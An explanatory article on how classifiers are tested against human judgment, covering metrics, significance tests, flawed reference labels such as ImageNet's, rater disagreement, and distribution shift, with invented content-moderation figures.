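# Testing a Classifier Against Human Judgment, and Why a Good Result Can Mislead

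## How is a classifier tested against human judgment?

A classifier is a trained model that assigns each input, such as a post or a photo, to one of a fixed set of categories. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and social media companies use them to find posts that break their rules. People used to do many of these sorting jobs, or still do them alongside the software, so the obvious standard for a new classifier is how well people do the same work. To compare the two, testers usually take a batch of examples for which somebody has already decided the right answers, give all of them to both the classifier and the people, and count each side's mistakes.

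Suppose a company that hosts users' posts runs such a comparison, and its classifier scores higher than its reviewers. The company must then decide whether to replace the reviewers with the classifier. Companies do face this choice. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares a new system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers, and deploys the system only once it consistently outperforms Meta's current methods. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon cut back on the outside firms that help it moderate content.

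### Training, holding out and setting a threshold

A classifier starts as a formula with many adjustable values. Training sets those values from labelled examples, here posts marked "violating" or "harmless". The training program runs a post through the formula, compares the resulting score with the label, and adjusts the values slightly to bring the score closer to the label. It repeats this for every post, usually many times. The resulting formula reproduces the labels fairly well, though nobody has written down what harassment looks like.

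This is also why a good score on the training examples is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on new ones. A flexible model can fit random quirks of its examples as well as real patterns, which is called overfitting. The notes for INFO 3370, a university course, compare three models. The most flexible one had the lowest error on the training data (0.462, against 0.472 and 0.474), but a simpler model did better on data outside the training set.

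Developers keep some labelled examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them only to measure the classifier. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Textbook author Sebastian Raschka describes the procedure in three steps: train the model, have it predict the labels of the test set, and count the wrong predictions.

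The test labels also have to be hidden from the developers. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers of a yearly contest in naming the objects in photographs did this. They published training images with labels and test images without them, and a server scored the predictions that entrants sent in. Such care is needed because people react to scores. A post on Google's blog *Policy by the Numbers* explains that when a team changes its model because of a score on the held-out data, the model comes to depend on that data, and the score can then keep rising while the true performance stays the same. A careful team therefore compares its versions on a separate set of examples and uses the test set once, at the end.

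Many classifiers produce a number, which a further rule turns into a verdict. In an example from Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a spam model gives an email a score of 0.75, meaning a 75% likelihood of spam, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an email goes into the spam folder. A higher threshold tends to produce fewer false alarms and more misses, and a lower one does the reverse. Testers should choose the threshold before the test, for the same reason that they should choose between versions beforehand. Each performance figure below applies to only one threshold.

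The reviewers then judge the same posts under the same rules, without seeing the classifier's verdicts or the reference labels. Reference labels are the answers that count as correct in the test, and one or more people usually set them. The reviewers' score against these labels is the human baseline, and the classifier's score is hard to interpret without it. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual people also disagree with the majority label, so even a person would fall short of a perfect score, by an amount that depends on the task. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) notes that there is no established criterion for deciding whether a score on one of the standard measures is good enough to justify replacing people.

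### A test with invented figures

In an invented example, a company draws 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 violate its rules according to the reference labels. The classifier catches 900 of those and wrongly flags 450 of the 9,000 harmless posts. A reviewer who judges the same posts catches 850 and wrongly flags 540.

| | Classifier | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 900 | 850 |
| Violating posts missed | 100 | 150 |
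| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 450 | 540 |
| Harmless posts left alone | 8,550 | 8,460 |
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| Recall | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| False-positive rate | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Precision | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which the answer matches the reference label. The classifier is right on 900 + 8,550 = 9,450 posts, or 94.5%, and the reviewer on 9,310. People quote this measure most readily, but it misleads most easily when one category is rare. In an extreme example from Google's machine-learning course, 1% of inputs are positive, so a model that always answers "negative" is 99% accurate but useless. Prevalence, the share of all inputs that are truly violating, is 10% in the invented test, so a program that never flags anything would be 90% accurate.

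Recall is the share of truly violating posts that the classifier or reviewer catches. The classifier catches 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. Recall matters to users who are targets of abuse. A user whose posts are all harmless cares instead about the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless posts that the classifier or reviewer wrongly flags. The classifier wrongly flags 450 out of 9,000, or 5%.

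Precision is the share of flagged posts that are truly violating. The classifier flags 900 + 450 = 1,350 posts, and 900 of these are violating, so its precision is 66.7% and one flag in three is a mistake. Precision is much lower than the 94.5% accuracy because harmless posts outnumber violating ones nine to one. The classifier wrongly flags only 5% of harmless posts, but that comes to 450 posts, half as many as it correctly flags.

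Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects agreement for chance. Two raters who flagged posts at random would still agree on most of them, simply because both leave most posts alone. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the agreement actually observed and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each side gave out as many flags as it did, but at random. The classifier flags 13.5% of the posts and the reference labels mark 10% as violating. Chance would make the two agree on "violating" in 0.135 × 0.10 = 1.35% of cases and on "harmless" in 0.865 × 0.90 = 77.85%, together 79.2%. Kappa is then (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792), or about 0.74. The same sum gives the reviewer 0.67. Perfect agreement would give 1, and the program that never flags anything gets exactly 0, which is a fairer description of it than 90%.

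In this example the classifier does better than the reviewer on every measure. It misses fewer violating posts and flags fewer harmless ones, so the company doesn't have to decide which mistake is worse. With a higher threshold, it might have to. Suppose the classifier then caught 800 violating posts and wrongly flagged 250 harmless ones. Its accuracy would rise to 95.5% and its precision to 76.2%, but its recall would fall to 80%, below the reviewer's 85%. Whether that version is "better than a person" depends on how harmful a missed post is compared with a wrongly flagged one, which the company can't determine by testing the classifier.

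### Whether the lead is luck

The classifier got 140 more posts right than the reviewer did, out of 10,000. A different sample of posts would have given a somewhat different number, so the company should check that a lead this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Because the classifier and the reviewer judged the same posts, the company can compare their judgments post by post.

Say that both are right on 8,980 posts and both wrong on 220. These 9,200 posts are no help in telling the two apart. On the remaining 800 exactly one of them is right: the classifier on 470, the reviewer on 330. If the two had the same underlying error rate, these 800 posts should split about evenly, as coin tosses would. McNemar's test, a standard check for paired results of this kind, measures how far the split is from even. It squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum:

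(470 − 330)² / (470 + 330) = 19,600 / 800 = 24.5

*Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025), which uses the test to compare two language models, first subtracts 1 from the difference to correct for small samples. Here, that lowers the result only from 24.5 to about 24.2. Two equally good judges would exceed 3.841, the threshold for statistical significance, by luck about one time in twenty, and would reach 24.5 less than once in a million tests. *Short text classification with machine learning in the social sciences* (2023) ran the test on classifiers of tweets about climate change and found no statistically significant difference between most pairs.

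The figure of 800 is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. If the classifier and the reviewer had never erred on the same post, they would have differed on 1,240 posts, and the statistic would still be a convincing 15.8. The size of the test matters far more. With the same percentages on 1,000 posts, the split would be 47 to 33 and the statistic 2.45, too low to rule out luck, even though the lead would still be 1.4 percentage points.

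Repeated attempts also weaken the result. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, recalls a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. Anyone who tests enough colours will eventually find one that seems linked to acne. Similarly, if a company tries twenty versions of its classifier on the test set and reports the best one, that version's score may be partly due to chance.

The company wants to replace its reviewers, but the calculation concerns only one of them, who may have been tired or new. Calderon and colleagues designed a test for this problem, with large language models in mind (systems trained on huge amounts of text, which can also sort items into categories). It needs at least three people and about 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one person at a time and measures, item by item, how well the model's labels match those of the remaining people and how well the left-out person's labels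 do. A paired test then compares the two, with an allowance in the model's favour because it is cheaper. The model passes if the test favours it over at least half of the people, after a correction for the number of comparisons. On nine of the ten datasets they studied, at least one model passed with some way of prompting it.

Omar and colleagues use panels instead, so the same people don't have to label every item. They collect several human labels for each item, replace one with the model's, and check whether agreement within the panel drops by more than a small margin. Across 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model used its best prompting method. Results varied greatly between datasets, so a pass on one task is poor evidence that a model will pass on another. Under both procedures, a model can pass even if it falls slightly short,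 so a pass is a weaker result than the outright lead in the invented example.

### Independent draws from one population

This arithmetic is meant to apply to posts that nobody has tested yet. Extending the test results to those posts requires the assumption that the data are independent and identically distributed, or "i.i.d." *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) explains that this means all examples come from the same probability distribution and are statistically independent of one another. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the example of eligible voters in the United States. Repeatedly picking a voter uniformly at random from the entire population produces an i.i.d. sample. For the company, the assumption is that the test posts and all future posts are independent draws from the same population of posts.

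The company can count 10,000 posts as 10,000 pieces of evidence only if the posts are independent. Suppose that 140 of them were copies of a single viral message, which the classifier judged correctly and the reviewer did not. Those copies alone would account for the classifier's entire lead, and McNemar's test would count one disagreement as 140. Posts that arrive in time order may not be independent either, because neighbouring posts tend to resemble each other. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* gives time-series data as an example of data that are not independent.

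The other half of the assumption, that the population stays the same, lets the company apply its 94.5% to future posts. If it holds, then with 10,000 independent draws, the classifier's accuracy on the whole population is very probably within about half a percentage point of the test result. But the company cannot draw at random from next year's posts, because nobody has written them yet, so it draws from posts it already has and assumes that future ones will be like them. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* notes that even defining a good population for a problem is often tricky, but then largely sets the matter aside, as is common in learning theory.

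*High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a letter by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, retells a conversation that he says he has heard too many times. An engineer reports that the model did well on the test set, the product manager replies that it doesn't work for the application, and the engineer repeats the test result. Both can be right if the application's inputs come from a different population than the test set.

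## What does "as good as a person" mean when people supply the answers?

In the invented test, people set the reference labels, and a human reviewer provided the baseline. "Better than a person" therefore means only that the classifier agreed with those labels more often than the reviewer did. If the labels are wrong or the reviewer was a poor choice, the classifier can score higher without judging posts any better than people do.

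The best-known claim that a classifier beat people concerns photographs. It depends on one person's work, and researchers have since found many mistakes in labels from the same photo collection.

### The ImageNet baseline

The yearly ImageNet contest asked entrants to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, among them cowboy boots, letter openers and about 120 breeds of dog. The organisers ranked entrants by top-5 error. A model names five categories for each photograph, and it gets the photograph right if the reference label is one of the five. In symbols,

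top-5 error = (1/N) Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ

where i runs over the N photographs, j runs over the five guesses, and d is 0 for a guess that matches the label and 1 for a guess that doesn't. The rule is lenient because many photographs show several objects but have only one label, and a model that names one of the other objects hasn't really made a mistake. The leniency matters a great deal. The best single model in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), a paper on image classifiers, missed the label with its first guess on 21.6% of photographs, but with all five guesses on only 5.7%.

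To measure how well people do, the organisers built a web page that showed one photograph next to the list of 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator clicked on five categories. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organisers relied on two annotators who had practised.

The first annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, at about one a minute. This annotator's top-5 error was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% on the same photographs for GoogLeNet, the model that won the 2014 contest. The second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error of 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Almost half of the second annotator's mistakes came from not noticing that the right category was on the list.

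*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* uses the first annotator's 5.1% error rate as its human-level figure. A combination of six models got 4.94%, which the paper describes as the first published case, to its authors' knowledge, of a model surpassing people on the contest. If only the second annotator had been tested, the 2013 winner's 11.7% would already have beaten "human performance". The two annotators together would have been harder to beat, since at least one of them was right on all but 2.4% of the 204 photographs that both labelled. That scoring is generous, though, because it gives them up to ten guesses between them.

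The lead over the first annotator was also tiny. On 1,500 photographs, the difference between 5.1% and 4.94% is about two errors, and a different sample of that size could easily have moved the annotator's figure by a percentage point in either direction.

The first annotator's mistakes came more from unfamiliarity with the categories than from failing to see objects. The organisers attributed 37% of them to fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, 24% to not knowing that a category existed, and 5% to having seen too few examples of it. By contrast, small or thin objects accounted for 21% of GoogLeNet's errors and photo filters for 13%. The annotator never missed an object because it was small or thin. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* cautions that its result does not mean machine vision is better than human vision in general, and notes that machines still made obvious errors on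 everyday objects that people find trivial.

### Relabelling the photographs

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that, to label pictures for ImageNet, its makers searched the internet for each category and then asked people whether each picture showed it. Someone who is asked only whether a picture shows a quill may say yes to a feather boa, because nobody has suggested that alternative. The list of categories also contains near-duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which nobody can reliably tell apart.

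Beyer and colleagues relabelled the contest's 50,000 validation photographs, which are separate from its test set. They kept the old label wherever a group of models all agreed with it, and sent the other 24,889 photographs to five raters each, who saw up to eight candidate labels side by side. They then compared the models with the old labels in cases where the two disagreed and the new labels supported exactly one of them. The old label was usually right when the model was an early one, but the best models of 2020 were right more often than the old labels, which means the contest had been counting many correct answers as mistakes.

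Faulty labels could also give a model an advantage over a person. A photograph of a desktop computer usually shows a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, all of which are ImageNet categories. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model picking at random among the correct answers would match the old label on 29.9% of the "desktop computer" photographs. Two of the top models matched it on 71.1%. They had learned from the training labels which of several correct answers counted as right in the contest. A person seeing the photographs for the first time can't know this, and would lose to such a model even if they recognised every object.

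*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough relabelling so far. The team trained seven annotators, gave them related categories in groups so that nobody had to keep 1,000 in mind, and revised the definitions whenever a new difficulty came up. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of photographs that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. They also found that 33.3% of the photographs have more than one valid label.

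The annotators were not wildlife experts, all had European backgrounds, and they saw models' suggestions, which may have influenced them. The 12% may not apply exactly to the human baseline, because Volkov and colleagues relabelled the validation photographs and the baseline comes from the test set. The contest's organisers had found only about five wrong labels among their 1,500 test photographs, but their method would probably find fewer. They were checking the mistakes of one annotator and one model, and one of the five allowed guesses often matches a wrong but plausible label, so no mistake is recorded. If the true share of wrong labels is anywhere near 12%, a lead of 0.16 percentage points is very weak evidence of who classifies photographs better.

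The new labels raised some models' scores more than others'. The first-guess accuracy of EVA-02, a model trained on ImageNet's own labels, rose from 91.3% to 91.4%, while that of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. On the 2,763 photographs with a single valid label that differed from the old one, GPT-5.4 was right more often than EVA-02 (46.1% against 35.6%), despite its much lower overall score. This is what one would expect if EVA-02 had learned some of the labellers' mistakes along with the categories.

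Even careful annotators missed some correct labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, used new labels for 625 of the categories. Their annotators then reviewed photographs on which GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, had disagreed with them, without knowing where each competing label came from. In about half of the disputes over photographs with a single label, they replaced their own label with GPT-4o's or added GPT-4o's to it. Adding a label is a smaller change than replacing one, and the figure covers only disputed photographs. Over all 625 categories, GPT-4o scored 82.4% on the new labels, well below the best models trained on ImageNet.

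Volkov and colleagues conclude that people and models together produce better labels than either does alone. In a second round of checking, they show annotators suggestions from stronger models. This probably improves the labels, but it also makes them less independent of the models that researchers will later test on them.

### When raters make the same mistake

A company can ask several raters about each post and take the majority answer as the reference label. This corrects most careless mistakes, because different raters make them on different posts. But when most raters are wrong about the same posts, the majority answer is wrong on those posts more often than a single rater's answer would be.

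Suppose that some harmless posts use a friendly greeting from a dialect that none of the raters speaks. The greeting sounds like abuse to outsiders, and each rater, judging alone, has a 70% chance of marking such a post as violating. If the company asks three raters, all three will be wrong on 0.7³ = 34.3% of these posts and exactly two will be wrong on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%, so the majority label will be wrong on 78.4%. With more raters, the majority would be wrong more often, on 83.7% of the posts with five raters and 92.2% with eleven.

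The company trains a classifier on labels like these. Most posts with the greeting are labeled "violating", so the classifier learns to flag every one of them. It then agrees with the reference labels on 78.4% of these posts. A fourth rater agrees with the reference label when the rater and the label are both wrong (0.7 × 0.784 = 54.9%) or both right (0.3 × 0.216 = 6.5%), which together is 61.4%. The classifier scores 17 percentage points higher than the rater, although it is wrong about every post. A classifier that judged every post correctly would score 21.6%.

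The scores would be exactly the same if the raters were good at the job. Suppose they are wrong on only 30% of these posts, and the classifier correctly learns to leave all the posts alone.

| | Raters wrong 30% of the time | Raters wrong 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority label is wrong | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Classifier agrees with the labels | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Another rater agrees with the labels | 61.4% | 61.4% |
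| Classifier is actually right | 100% | 0% |
| Another rater is actually right | 70% | 30% |

In both columns the classifier beats the rater because it always gives the raters' most common answer, while each rater sometimes gives a different one. This consistency is good only if the most common answer is right, which can't be determined by comparing the classifier with the labels.

In a real test, such posts would be mixed in with easier ones. Suppose they make up a tenth of the posts, and that on the other nine tenths the labels are correct and the classifier and the reviewer each match 95% of them. Against the labels, the classifier then scores 93.3% and the reviewer 91.6%, a slightly larger lead than in the first invented test. But the classifier is actually right on 85.5% of all posts, and the reviewer on 88.5%.

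The leave-one-out procedure by Calderon and colleagues does not prevent this problem either. On the posts with the greeting, the classifier agrees with any given rater 70% of the time. Two raters agree only when both are wrong or both are right, which happens 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). The posts that the classifier gets wrong would therefore count in its favour. The procedure tests whether a model can stand in for one of these raters, and in this example the classifier can, even though it repeats their mistakes.

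### When people disagree about the answer

In the dialect example, the posts were harmless whatever the raters thought. With toxic comments there is often no such fact, because people hold different views about what is acceptable. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Even when they all found a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

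A majority vote hides these differences, and it tends to hide the same people's views each time. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) point out that the group a hateful post targets may be a small fraction of the raters. If its members recognise an insult that everyone else misses, the majority label is "harmless", and a classifier that also misses the insult is marked correct. Raters who identify as African American or as LGBTQ do judge comments that mention these groups differently from raters who identify as neither.

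Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, worked out how much this changes a classifier's score by comparing each of its answers with the views of individual raters instead of the majority label. Raters also make slips, which shouldn't count against the classifier, so Gordon and colleagues used cases in which the same person had judged the same comment twice to estimate how often this happens.

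If a rater departs from their usual answer with probability p, the two judgments differ when exactly one of them is a slip, so the share of repeated judgments that differ is

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

For one group of contested comments, raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives p = 17.6%. Gordon and colleagues used p to remove the estimated slips from the count. A six-to-four split among the raters, for example, becomes roughly two to one. They then drew several new labels for each comment from the corrected split and scored the classifier against all of them.

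They applied this method to a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They measured performance with ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A classifier with a design popular among entrants to a Jigsaw competition scored 0.973 against the majority labels but 0.726 against individual raters. Its recall fell from 82.7% to 49.9%, while its precision hardly changed (52.7% and 51.4%).

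Better training would not have closed much of this gap. Gordon and colleagues also scored a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer, which is the best any classifier can do if it must give everyone the same answer.

| Task | Measure | Against majority labels | Against individual raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | ROC AUC | 1.0 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 100% | 62.6% |
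| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 100% | 79.5% |
| Photographs in ten simple categories | Accuracy | 100% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | Accuracy | 100% | 99.7% |

The real classifier's score of 0.726 was thus almost as good as the imaginary one's 0.734. Most of its remaining "errors" were answers that only some raters would have accepted. For simple photographs and word meanings, where people largely agree, the ordinary score is a reasonable guide.

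The exact figures depend on how one estimates the slips. Another method, meant for data in which nobody judged the same item twice, raises the imaginary classifier's score on toxic comments from 0.734 to 0.806. The drop from 1.0 is large under either method. Gordon and colleagues also checked the correction on a small set of comments that some raters had judged at least three times. The correction moved the ROC AUC only about a third of the way to the correct value.

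Even when a company defines the right answer as whatever its written rules require, its moderators may disagree about how to apply them. Gordon and colleagues cite earlier research in which expert moderators of a popular Reddit forum disagreed on 29% of the posts they removed. Their kappa was 0.46, far below the 0.67 of the reviewer in the invented test. If moderators like these supply both the reference answers and the human score, a classifier can match "human performance" while disagreeing quite often with any particular moderator.

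### Choosing the people

The choice of people can also tilt a test in favour of humans. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) compared professional reviewers with six models on 1,500 social media videos. The researchers work for Zefr, a company that helps advertisers keep their advertisements away from unsuitable videos. The task was to recognise videos about drugs, alcohol and tobacco, videos about death, injury and war, and videos for children. The reviewers had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, of 0.98, while the models scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

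However, the professional reviewers had also set the labels. Their 0.98 comes from a senior team member who checked a sample of their work and rarely overruled them. This was an easier test than the models faced, because the colleague was checking answers the reviewers had already given, while the models had to match those answers. A second team that labelled the same videos from scratch would very probably have scored below 0.98, though nobody knows by how much.

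The reviewers and the models also worked under different conditions. The reviewers did this kind of work professionally, while the models were given a set of yes-or-no questions and no training for the task. The reviewers considered both picture and sound in up to the first minute of each video. Google's Gemini models received the video file, but the models from OpenAI and Meta received only still frames and a transcript.

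Some of the gap is surely real. All six models mistook a Japanese video about caffeine addiction for one about drugs, and two of them put a lawn-care company's video titled "grass dealer" in the same category. But the reviewers' lead came mostly from precision. The model with the highest recall caught 98% of the unsuitable videos, against 97% for the reviewers, but its precision was 84%, against their 98%. The cheapest of the models tied for the top score cost $28 for the whole job and the reviewers cost $974, so an advertiser might prefer the model even if it accepts Zefr's figures. The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

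A fairer test would take its labels from people outside the human baseline who are better able to judge the material than either the baseline group or the classifier. These can be speakers of the dialect, members of the group that a post targets, or the person who wrote it. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper". Volkov and colleagues traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah, and the snake turned out to be a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical. Even a large vote among non-experts would probably not have settled which species it was.

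The baseline should consist of the people the classifier would replace, with enough of them to show how much they differ. The ImageNet organisers tested only two annotators, whose error rates were 5.1% and 12.0%, and an average would describe neither. A company would learn more from knowing how many of its reviewers the classifier beats, and whether the reviewers who beat it are the ones who handle the difficult cases.

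Time and context matter as much. A reviewer with a few seconds for each post will make mistakes they would avoid with a minute to think, so the test should give reviewers the same time they get at work, or the company should say that it didn't. If reviewers normally see the conversation around a post, they should see it in the test too, even if the classifier can't use it. Removing it would lower the human baseline without improving the classifier.

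Finally, people and the classifier need a comparable chance to learn what the labellers mean by each category. Written instructions are rarely enough, because a classifier also learns the labellers' unwritten habits from its training labels, as the top models did with the desktop computers. People can learn some of these habits by practising with feedback. The first ImageNet annotator practised on 500 photographs, while the models in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* trained on about 1.2 million.

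## What does a win on the test set prove, and what does it leave open?

The company's classifier got 94.5% of 10,000 test posts right. If the posts are independent draws from one population, and the company settled on this classifier before looking at them, a theorem limits how far that score is likely to be from the classifier's accuracy on the whole population. For answers that are either right or wrong, Hoeffding's inequality is

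P(|measured − true| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where n is the number of posts and ε is the size of the error. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) = √(3.689 / 20,000) = 0.0136

In at least 95 out of 100 such tests, then, the measured accuracy will be within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one. This holds for any classifier and any population of posts, however strange. It is also more cautious than it needs to be, because it allows for an accuracy of 50%, where scores vary most from sample to sample. The usual normal approximation uses the measured accuracy instead:

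1.96 × √(0.945 × 0.055 / 10,000) = 0.0045

That is about 0.45 points either way. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) uses an exact method and reports a margin of at most one point either way for 10,000 items, and less when accuracy is high.

The classifier's lead over the reviewer is solid too. Exactly one of the two was right on 800 posts, and the normal approximation then gives a range of about 0.85 to 1.95 percentage points for the true lead. Figures based on part of the test set are less certain. The classifier's 90% recall, for example, was measured on only 1,000 violating posts, so it could be off by almost two points.

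A larger test narrows all these intervals. Four times as many posts would halve them, and a million posts would reduce the 0.45 points to 0.045. But the theorem applies only to the test distribution, the population from which the test posts came. If next month's posts come from a different population, even a very precise measurement of the classifier's accuracy on last month's posts may not hold for them.

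### How live inputs can differ

Let x be a post, y its correct label, and p(x, y) the probability of drawing that post with that label. Distribution shift means that p(x, y) is different in the test and in use. Two ways of writing this probability help to describe what has changed:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how common a post is, p(y | x) is how likely each label is to be correct for that post, p(y) is how common each label is, and p(x | y) describes what posts with that label look like.

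In covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y | x) stays the same. During an election, users write far more about politics, but the rules apply to each post as they did before. Groh (2022), in *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data*, gives the example of an animal classifier that is tested on images of cows in meadows and later used on images of cows on beaches. The correct label is still "cow". Covariate shift can even raise accuracy if the inputs that become more common are easy to classify.

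In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. An abusive community might move to the site and triple the share of violating posts, while the abuse itself reads the same as before. Recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, because each depends only on posts with one true label, but precision and accuracy can change. Groh's formula for label shift holds p(y | x) fixed instead. Then p(y) can change only if p(x) does, which would make label shift a case of covariate shift, so most writers hold p(x | y) fixed.

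In concept shift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays the same. For example, the company bans a slogan it used to allow, or zoologists split one bird species into two, so the same photograph needs a new label. A classifier that keeps giving its old answers is now wrong in these cases, and retesting it with the old labels won't reveal the errors.

Groh notes that most real shifts mix these. New slang brings unfamiliar words and gives familiar words new meanings. The company can notice a change in p(x) by comparing old posts with new ones, without labelling any, but it can't check p(y | x) this way. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) point out in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that nobody can statistically verify the covariate shift assumption when the new inputs have no labels.

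### When a new kind of post becomes common

Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 test posts use a meme that appeared a few weeks before the test, and that the classifier is right on 280 of them and the reviewer on 425. Their overall scores are still 94.5% and 93.1%, so the classifier must be right on 9,170 of the other 9,500 posts and the reviewer on 8,885.

| | Classifier | Reviewer | Classifier's lead |
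|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 familiar posts | 96.5% | 93.5% | 3.0 points |
| 500 new posts | 56.0% | 85.0% | −29.0 points |
| All 10,000 | 94.5% | 93.1% | 1.4 points |

The classifier wins overall because the new posts are only 5% of the test. If their share is s, and each side stays as accurate as before on each kind of post, the classifier's lead in percentage points is

3.0 × (1 − s) − 29.0 × s = 3.0 − 32.0 × s

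which is zero when s = 3/32, or about 9.4%. Once more than 9.4% of all posts use the meme, the reviewer is the better judge. The meme doesn't even have to double its share for this to happen.

| Share of new posts | Classifier | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 93.5% |
| 5% (the test) | 94.5% | 93.1% |
| 9.4% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 15% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 84.4% | 91.0% |

At 30%, the classifier has lost about ten points and the reviewer about two. The classifier's loss is more than twenty times the 0.45-point margin for chance from the normal approximation. This is pure covariate shift, because neither the classifier nor the correct label of any post has changed.

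The 9.4% break-even point is uncertain. The 29-point gap comes from only 500 posts and could easily be five points wider or narrower, which alone would put the break-even point anywhere from about 8% to 11%. The break-even point could also change if the reviewers get used to the meme or the company retrains the classifier on it.

The classifier's win can hold even when the mix of posts changes a good deal, if it is only slightly worse than the reviewer on the new posts. If it trailed by five points on those posts instead of 29, the reviewer would do better overall only once new posts made up more than 37.5% of the total. The company needs to know how the two compare on each kind of post, which an overall score hides. The company has no figure for any kind of post that was missing from the test.

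### When violations are rare

One in ten test posts violated the rules, but the share on the whole site may be much lower, say one in 1,000. Suppose this is the only difference, so the classifier keeps its 90% recall and 5% false-positive rate, and the reviewer keeps 85% and 6%. A million live posts would then include 1,000 that violate the rules.

| | Classifier | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Violating posts caught | 900 | 850 |
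| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 49,950 | 59,940 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 1.4% |
| Accuracy | 95.0% | 94.0% |

In the test, precision was 66.7% for the classifier and 61.2% for the reviewer. Now more than 98 of every 100 flags are mistakes for both. If the company deletes flagged posts automatically, it will delete about 55 harmless posts for each violating one. The classifier's accuracy has meanwhile risen slightly, from 94.5% to 95.0%, so a company that watched only accuracy would think results had improved.

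The classifier is still ahead, however, and it would be at any prevalence. The ratio of correct flags to wrong ones is

(prevalence / (1 − prevalence)) × (recall / false-positive rate)

and recall divided by the false-positive rate is 18 for the classifier and about 14 for the reviewer. A change in prevalence multiplies both by the same factor. The classifier also keeps its lead in accuracy, because it makes fewer mistakes than the reviewer on violating posts and on harmless ones.

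At the higher threshold from the first invented test, the classifier caught 80% of violating posts and wrongly flagged 2.8% of harmless ones. It was worse than the reviewer at finding violations but better at leaving harmless posts alone, so which of the two is more accurate depends on the share of violating posts. The classifier's accuracy would drop below the reviewer's if that share were more than about 39%, which is unlikely on a whole site but quite possible in a queue of posts that users have reported.

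### Why a threshold may not carry over

These figures assume that the classifier's scores mean the same thing in use as they did in the test. In an extreme case, every violating post in the test scores between 0.7 and 0.9 and every harmless post between 0.1 and 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 separates them perfectly. Then the company launches a phone app on which people write shorter posts, and the classifier gives each of these half the score it would give a longer one. On the app, violating posts score between 0.35 and 0.45, and harmless ones between 0.05 and 0.25. A threshold of 0.3 would still separate these posts perfectly, but at 0.6 the classifier catches none of the violating ones.

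The ROC AUC is a perfect 1 in both cases, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and halving them all doesn't change their order. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023), in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, warn that researchers who report only this measure can miss a large change in the scores. They say such changes are quite common when data come from different sources, though they illustrate the problem with a constructed example and don't measure how often it does harm. They recommend applying one fixed threshold to both datasets and reporting how much recall and the false-positive rate change.

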